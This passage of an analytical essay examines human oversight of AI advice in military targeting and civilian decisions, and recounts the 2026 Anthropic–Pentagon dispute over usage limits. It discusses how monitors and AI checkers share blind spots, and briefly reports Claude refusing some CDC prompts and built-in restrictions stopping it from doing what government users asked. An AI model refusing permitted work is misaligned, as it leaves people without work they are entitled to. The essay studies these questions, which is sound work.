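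A separate House bill from July would require a human to make the final decision whenever the American military uses lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would probably change little for decision support. Pentagon policy already requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026), and a commander who approved 300 recommendations in a night would still meet the bill's requirement by making the final decision on each one.

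Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive and make it more specific. They would require a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, careful human review of each target at every stage, and logs that an auditor can read. Naming a person would make it easier to find out what happened, but that person could become another of Elish's crumple zones unless they also control how many people review the targets.

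The United States has also promoted the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023), which more than 50 countries have endorsed. Unlike the directive, it covers decision support. It says that states should train the people who use or approve military AI well enough to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is not binding, and training is its only remedy for that bias. In the experiments on cadets and doctors, trained participants still followed some wrong advice.

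### Can an oversight rule make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. A government can then adopt a faulty or controversial tool, point to the official who reviews its output, and avoid asking whether it should use the tool at all. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the official.

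Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision, and to show evidence that its planned form of oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would suit a welfare office better than an air force, which can't publish how it chooses targets, although inspectors with security clearances could do some of this review.

The best evidence against Green's pessimism comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a program gives the screener a risk score from 1 to 20, and the screener decides whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault caused the program to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared these with the scores it should have displayed. Screeners were less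 likely to follow the program's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

The screeners were making real decisions at work, which makes the result more convincing than those of most experiments. It does not show that they caught most of the errors, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. Unlike many reviewers, the screeners had also heard what the caller said and could look up the family's records themselves.

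*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several reasons besides accuracy to involve a person, such as treating the affected person with dignity, giving reasons, and slowing a process down. An official who listens to a claimant may be worth having even if the official's decisions are no more accurate than the software's. But the agency has to be clear about what the official is there to do, because listening requires an hour with the claimant and catching errors requires the original records.

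Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of the evidence that overseers are unreliable and concludes that institutions should check the overseers too. That seems the most useful answer to Green. An oversight rule gives false comfort mainly when nobody measures whether reviewers catch errors, and organisations can measure this.

### How long it takes to check 1,000 targets

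Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets for one day, about as many as American forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. If two people each spend 30 minutes checking every target, the work takes 1,000 staff-hours, or about 84 people on 12-hour shifts without breaks. A team of 20 on the same shifts would have 14.4 minutes per target if only one person checked each.

An army can do some of this work in advance, because some targets are buildings that planners have known about for years. If staff have already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets, one person might need only five minutes to check each of those for recent changes, and only the 200 new targets would need the full check.

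| Arrangement | Staff-hours on the day | People on a 12-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| Two people spend 30 minutes each on all 1,000 targets | 1,000 | 84 |
| One person spends 14.4 minutes on each target | 240 | 20 |
| 800 targets vetted earlier get a five-minute check by one person; 200 new ones get 30 minutes from each of two people | 267 | 23 |

If the early vetting were already done, 23 people could do the rest, only three more than the small team. The early vetting would take 800 staff-hours, which five people could finish in four ordinary working weeks. So a high number of strikes in one day does not prove that nobody checked them properly. An army that plans a campaign in advance also has little excuse for leaving the checks to the final night.

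Central Command reviewed its targets before the war with Iran, but it is still unclear whether the review included the optional vetting of the underlying intelligence. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping that vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Early vetting also has to be good, because a five-minute check for recent changes will not find a years-old mistake like the one in Minab. Vetting helps only if the results reach the people who plan the strike, and the analyst's 2019 note never reached them.

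Faster software can remove some of these earlier checks without anyone deciding that it should. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another. If AI takes over the planners' work, the final reviewer may be the only check left. An army comparing its new process with the old one should therefore count everyone who used to look at a target, not only the person who gave final approval.

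### What reviewers need besides time

Extra time does little for a reviewer who can see only the data the software used. The officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could go back to the original intelligence. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, says that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She adds that AI makes it easier to feel confident while seeing less of the sources. A screen could help by listing the source and date of each fact and showing when two apparently separate facts come from the same database.

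Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. Assaad and Dorsey argue in the Perry World House paper that people must keep the authority to override or question AI recommendations, particularly when time is short. In practice, a refusal has to stop the strike, or the letter ending someone's benefits, until a more senior person has looked at it. A reviewer who can only write an objection while the process continues does not have this authority.

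A competent reviewer understands both the software and the subject. For example, they should know that the tool does badly with old records and what a school looks like from above. Just Security warns that oversight can turn into a "procedural formality" if operators lose the expertise and confidence to assess the output. Laboratory tests of a model don't show whether this is happening. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that armed forces learn little from such tests about how people use AI under stress, in a hierarchy and with little time. Staff could instead rehearse with the real screens at the pace they expect in a war.

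Even competent people with authority will hesitate to refuse if refusing causes them more trouble than approving. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that armed forces use targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. A reviewer who holds up a tenth of them may look like an obstacle. A benefits official faces similar pressure if rejecting a fraud warning means filling in a form but accepting one takes a click. Employers can reduce the pressure by asking for the same short explanation for approvals and refusals, and by not ranking staff on how many cases they clear. They should not reward refusals either, since a reviewer who rejects good advice can leave a patient untreated or a soldier unprotected.

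The most famous refusal came in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. By his own account, his superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him for not filling in the log. Keating observes that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Petrov in mind. But Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm that most reviewers of a ranked list don't have. An attack with only a handful of missiles made little sense, and ground radar did not confirm it.

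Finally, people learn to judge advice by finding out when it was wrong. Tech Policy Press reports that the Pentagon, asked about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had played a part. If so, nobody could have told the software's users which of its recommendations had failed. The feedback that does arrive is often one-sided. A benefits office hears from people who appeal against a refusal, but rarely from people it paid by mistake. A hospital may find out when a patient it sent home comes back, but not when the patient goes to a different hospital. Organisations have to look for the missing outcomes, for example by following up a random sample of cases.

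### Remedies that researchers have tested

One simple way to reduce reliance on wrong advice is to make people form their own view before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people who were choosing lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. In one of the other designs, participants had to wait for the advice, and in the other they had to ask for it. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, which is a problem for a company that sells software to its users.

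Asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer may simply make them stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. Judging first therefore suits tasks in which people are about as good as the software. It could make the results worse where the software is much better, as in the earlier example of the nurse.

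A second reviewer may make the same mistake as the first if both have the same information. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss a problem that the automation failed to flag, and to follow a wrong instruction that other instruments contradicted. Training that focused on automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed unflagged problems.

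Second readers probably do more good when an organisation uses them selectively. In a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) had an AI system sort the mammograms by risk. Two radiologists read the riskiest images and one read the rest. With this approach, radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the group where two radiologists read every image, and had 44 percent less reading to do. They could also see the AI's risk score and marks, so the sorting alone may not explain the gain. A targeting staff could similarly double-check the buildings with the oldest records or the most homes nearby.

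Software can also show how uncertain its answers are. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people answers to medical questions from an AI-assisted search tool. When the tool expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and got more answers right. The benefit depends on whether the software expresses doubt where it is likely to be wrong. If a database is outdated, a program may assign a 98 percent probability that its label matches the record and have no way to detect that the record is wrong. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust a model to the right degree but did not by themselves improve decisions. Improvement may also depend on whether people have information the model lacks.

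People also stop looking for things they seldom find, a problem that planted errors address. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures for a particular object. Participants missed it 7 percent of the time when half the pictures contained it, but 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Airports therefore insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage and tell the screener afterwards. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested a similar method for automated advice with 24 people running a simulated life-support system. Those who had seen the automation fail a few times in training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

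Planting errors also lets an organisation measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, a figure missing from most public accounts of oversight. If it inserts 50 errors into a month's work and reviewers catch 40, it can estimate that they catch roughly 70 to 90 percent of errors of that kind. A hospital or a welfare office could do this every month, as long as it removes the planted errors before they affect anyone. An air force would be safer running the test in a copy of its system, because a fake target that reviewers missed could get someone killed.

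### Changes to American targeting after Minab

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which retells a Bloomberg report of 22 September, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System since the strike on the school. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. Staff have added public information on civilian activity near targets. They also follow stronger procedures for updating the information on a planned target before a commander authorises the strike.

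The new public sources are probably the most valuable change, because the school had been visible online for years. More flags will help only if people act on them, and CNN reports that officials did not do so before the strike. None of the published changes requires anyone to stop when Maven raises a flag. A stronger rule would block a strike until a named officer recorded why the warning did not matter.

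The Yeshiva World notes that Maven still can't correct the military's official databases. If an analyst investigates a flag, finds that the target is a school and rejects it, the old label may remain in the database, where the next planner could find it. Corrections therefore need to be made in the database as well as in Maven.

Perry World House describes how operators turned Maven from a video analysis tool into a targeting tool, and argues that a change of function calls for a new legal review. Software that helps decide whether a building is civilian has arguably taken on another new function. Frequent changes also make operators' work harder, because what they learned about Maven's mistakes in March may no longer be true in October.

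Six days before the Bloomberg report, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group of House members, held a hearing on the wider problem, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The five witnesses included Feldstein and experts from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. Nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir testified, so the hearing gave the public no official account of how reviewers had worked on the day of the strike.

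Palantir has since begun to emphasise civilian protection in its marketing, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). That could help civilians if it means armed forces will start to ask for such features, which Larry Lewis said they rarely do.

### Can AI check AI?

The changes to Maven rely partly on AI to catch errors in recommendations that AI helped to produce. Software can compare old and new photographs of every target on a list without getting tired. But its review is independent only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the AI it is checking.

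Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a second program with its own sources catches 90 percent of errors. It would catch 18 and miss two. But if ten of the 20 errors come from an old database that the second program also relies on, it would catch none of those ten and nine of the others, leaving 11 wrong targets. A better program would hardly help, because even a perfect one would miss the ten errors from the database. A second source of data, such as recent photographs or a public map, could allow even a mediocre program to catch them.

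Using a different company's model does not guarantee independent errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. With three wrong options per question, models choosing among them at random would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

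A second program that shares some of the first one's blind spots can still be worth using if it directs people to the cases that most need checking. If it also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the 980 good targets, it will flag 58 targets in all, including the nine errors it catches. If each takes one person 30 minutes to check, three people could finish in a single shift. But staff might treat the other 942 as correct, although 11 of them are wrong. Having people check a random sample of the unflagged targets against separate sources would help commanders estimate how many errors the software is missing.

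It also matters who does the review. Palantir, the Maven office and Central Command built, manage or use the system they have now modified, and evidence that it still fails would embarrass all three. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. A pause in the middle of a war could be dangerous, especially if it left troops without protection, so a workable rule might halt only planned strikes on fixed buildings while auditors look for the same fault elsewhere on the target list. In the Minab case, auditors would have searched the remaining targets for other old labels before the second day's strikes.

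## Whether war and everyday life need different rules

Companies sell closely related AI models to armies, welfare offices and the public, but lawmakers mostly write separate rules for each. The EU's AI Act, for example, regulates software that scores benefit claimants and exempts software that ranks targets for an army. Separate rules make sense only if war and everyday life differ in ways that matter to the people harmed by bad advice.

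| | A private question to a chatbot | A decision on welfare, policing or care | An air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | Usually the user | The claimant, suspect or child | People at or near the target |
| Consent | The user chose to ask, perhaps without knowing the risks | None | None |
| Reversibility | A refund is possible; a missed blood clot can kill | An office can repay a benefit but cannot give back days in a cell | None for the dead |
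| Time to decide | Minutes to weeks | Hours for a child in danger, weeks for most claims | Seconds under attack, months for a fixed building |
| Deception | Sellers may plant misleading web pages | Some claimants and suspects hide facts | The enemy uses decoys and false signals |
| Secrecy | The user has the conversation, the company has the test results | Agencies may hide their methods, but courts can often demand them | Most records are classified |
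| Feedback on errors | The user often finds out, the company often does not | Appeals reveal some errors | The attacker may never learn who died |
| Remedy | A lawsuit, often a hard one | An appeal, sometimes compensation | Rarely more than a voluntary payment |

The biggest difference is between people who ask an AI for advice themselves and people affected by advice given to others. Someone who asks a chatbot about a painful calf can ignore the answer or get a second opinion, but a claimant, a suspect or a family living beside a target did not ask for the advice and may never learn that it existed.

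When public officials act on AI advice, mistakes hurt other people, as in war, but can be corrected afterwards, as in civilian life. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched blurry shop footage to his driving licence photo. A security contractor had also picked him out of a photo line-up, but had seen only the footage, so this second check added almost nothing. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people on a face match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. Someone wrongly marked by targeting software has no such chance to correct the mistake.

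An enemy also makes test results less useful. Suppose software labels one bus in 100 as a missile launcher during testing. If the enemy discovers that a certain tarpaulin causes the error, it can cover empty buses to waste the attacker's missiles, or park a covered bus beside a clinic to provoke a strike that kills civilians. The test result is then of little use for predicting the error rate in battle, because the enemy chooses what the software is shown. Benefit fraudsters exploit errors in a similar way, but they have far fewer resources and usually don't want the benefits office to harm bystanders.

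### What the same rules could cover

People sometimes follow wrong advice in both war and everyday life, as the cadets and doctors did. The Israeli officer who called himself "a stamp of approval" and a lender that almost always follows a credit score both raise doubt about whether anyone examined the case, because a signature shows only who had authority.

A common rule could require any organisation that uses AI advice about other people to measure how many errors its reviewers catch and to record what evidence the reviewers saw, even if only inspectors with security clearance could read an air force's records. It would also keep safeguards in place when a product moves from one setting to another. Palantir, for example, sells software to armies, police forces and health services.

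Rules on what a model may answer are harder to share, because limits designed for the public can hinder a government agency with good reasons to ask. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes how the company's safeguards differ by customer. The commercial version of Claude has monitoring that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security users, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. In 2025 the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, and Claude refused some of its prompts.

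### What war needs rules of its own for

The law of war already requires attackers to verify their targets, holds commanders responsible for their subordinates and requires states to pay compensation for breaches. Many civilian duties would be hard to apply in combat. For example, an attacker cannot notify the people in a target building and let them appeal. The law of war also lets commanders weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, which a welfare office may not do.

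Delay can also lead to deaths. Klare reports that American officials value Maven's speed because it lets them strike Iranian forces before those forces can recover. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worries that approval at that pace could become "a mere formality". Whether speed or careful review should take priority depends on what would happen during the delay.

Suppose a rocket launcher is killing one person in a town every two hours, on average. Software has located it, but there is a 2 percent chance that the location is actually a house with ten people inside. A two-hour check that always catches this mistake would save 0.2 lives on average, but the delay would lead to about one extra death. If the chance of a mistake were 20 percent, the check would save two lives on average, and the delay would lead to less than one extra death. If the target were a warehouse that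 threatened nobody for the next month, even a 2 percent chance of a mistake would justify the check.

Like commanders, doctors treating a stroke must weigh a longer review against the harm of waiting. A rule that allows shorter reviews should therefore depend on how much harm waiting would do in the particular case, which commanders can be required to state, and not on whether there is a war. War does need separate rules on notice, appeal, compensation and secrecy.

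### Anthropic's two limits

Suppliers can also set rules by limiting how customers use their products. In 2026, such limits led to an open conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

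Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the American radio station WFMD. The Pentagon objected to a company having a say in military decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said that Anthropic had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call for permission if it needed an exception. If that is accurate, a commander might have had to call a company in the middle of a crisis, which is a serious objection. Michael also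 complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Even if the Pentagon had no wish to do what the terms prohibited, it had a reason not to accept them, because "mass surveillance" has no sharp boundary and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to decide where it lay. Anthropic did not want to rely on laws that it thought had gaps and that a later government could change.

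On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to phase Claude out. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* reported in March that American forces were still using Claude daily.

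### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the company challenged each label in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one label, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque AI models, and had offered nothing to rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

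On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. The law that Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the 2018 law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority took to include people with good motives. The majority accepted that Anthropic could manipulate Claude without a hidden switch, because it shapes each new version through training and the Pentagon will keep needing new versions. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) adds that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

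The two courts were interpreting different laws, so their readings could differ, but they also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The Washington majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions.

Any model trained to refuse some requests might refuse an order in the middle of an operation. That fear is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier that trains its models this way, and changing the contract would not change the training. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, which should catch many such refusals, though probably not all. The stronger argument for the label is that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, but judges disagreed about whether the label was a security finding or a punishment. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the law was aimed at deception, not at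 a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now the surviving label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, including those that contractors run for it.

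### What rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The extracts OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes, but state that its system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI later added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare would have applied even if Pentagon policy changed, while OpenAI's similar-looking clause depends on that policy. OpenAI also promised technical safeguards. Amodei dismissed them as "safety theater" in a leaked memo, but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

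A supplier can drop the limits it sets for itself. Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons after its staff protested against Project Maven in 2018, but it dropped the pledge in February 2025.

Neither of the limits Anthropic defended restricted the advice Claude could give human decision-makers. Under its terms, Claude could still summarise intelligence or help staff rank targets for a commander to approve. The terms would not have stopped an analyst from turning a chatbot's mistake into a false report about a Chinese ship.

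### Who should set the limits?

Suppliers know the most about how their models fail, so they have a good claim to say what a model can't do reliably, just as a crane's manufacturer states the heaviest load it can lift. They have a weaker claim to decide whom a government may watch, because that is a political question. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company embedded in military systems should not keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A supplier's veto is also a poor safeguard for civilians, because Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and Hegseth told the company that he had other suppliers who had never raised its concerns.

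An army knows what its operations require, and it must obey the law of war whatever its suppliers say. But if it alone sets the limits on AI advice, it can relax them whenever they slow it down. A rule allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the law does not specify how carefully an officer must check a recommendation. Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics at Oxford, told Channel 4 News that neither Amodei nor the Pentagon should draw the moral boundaries, because that is a matter for international humanitarian law. She is right in principle, but states would first have to agree on more detailed rules.

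A national legislature can act sooner, and voters can replace its members. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill in June to keep humans in authority over lethal force. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcome the Senate's efforts but see important gaps in the protection of civilians. Legislators know less than engineers about how a model fails, and rules that name particular techniques will quickly become outdated. Legislators could instead require suppliers to disclose known failures and armies to prove that their reviewers catch errors, leaving the methods to the people who run the systems.

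The case for legislation is stronger in war than in civilian life because military suppliers have less reason to set limits themselves. Families are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT answers that they say it should have withheld, so a consumer company can lose money by setting too few limits. American courts have largely shielded military suppliers from such claims, and Anthropic lost its largest military customer by insisting on two limits.
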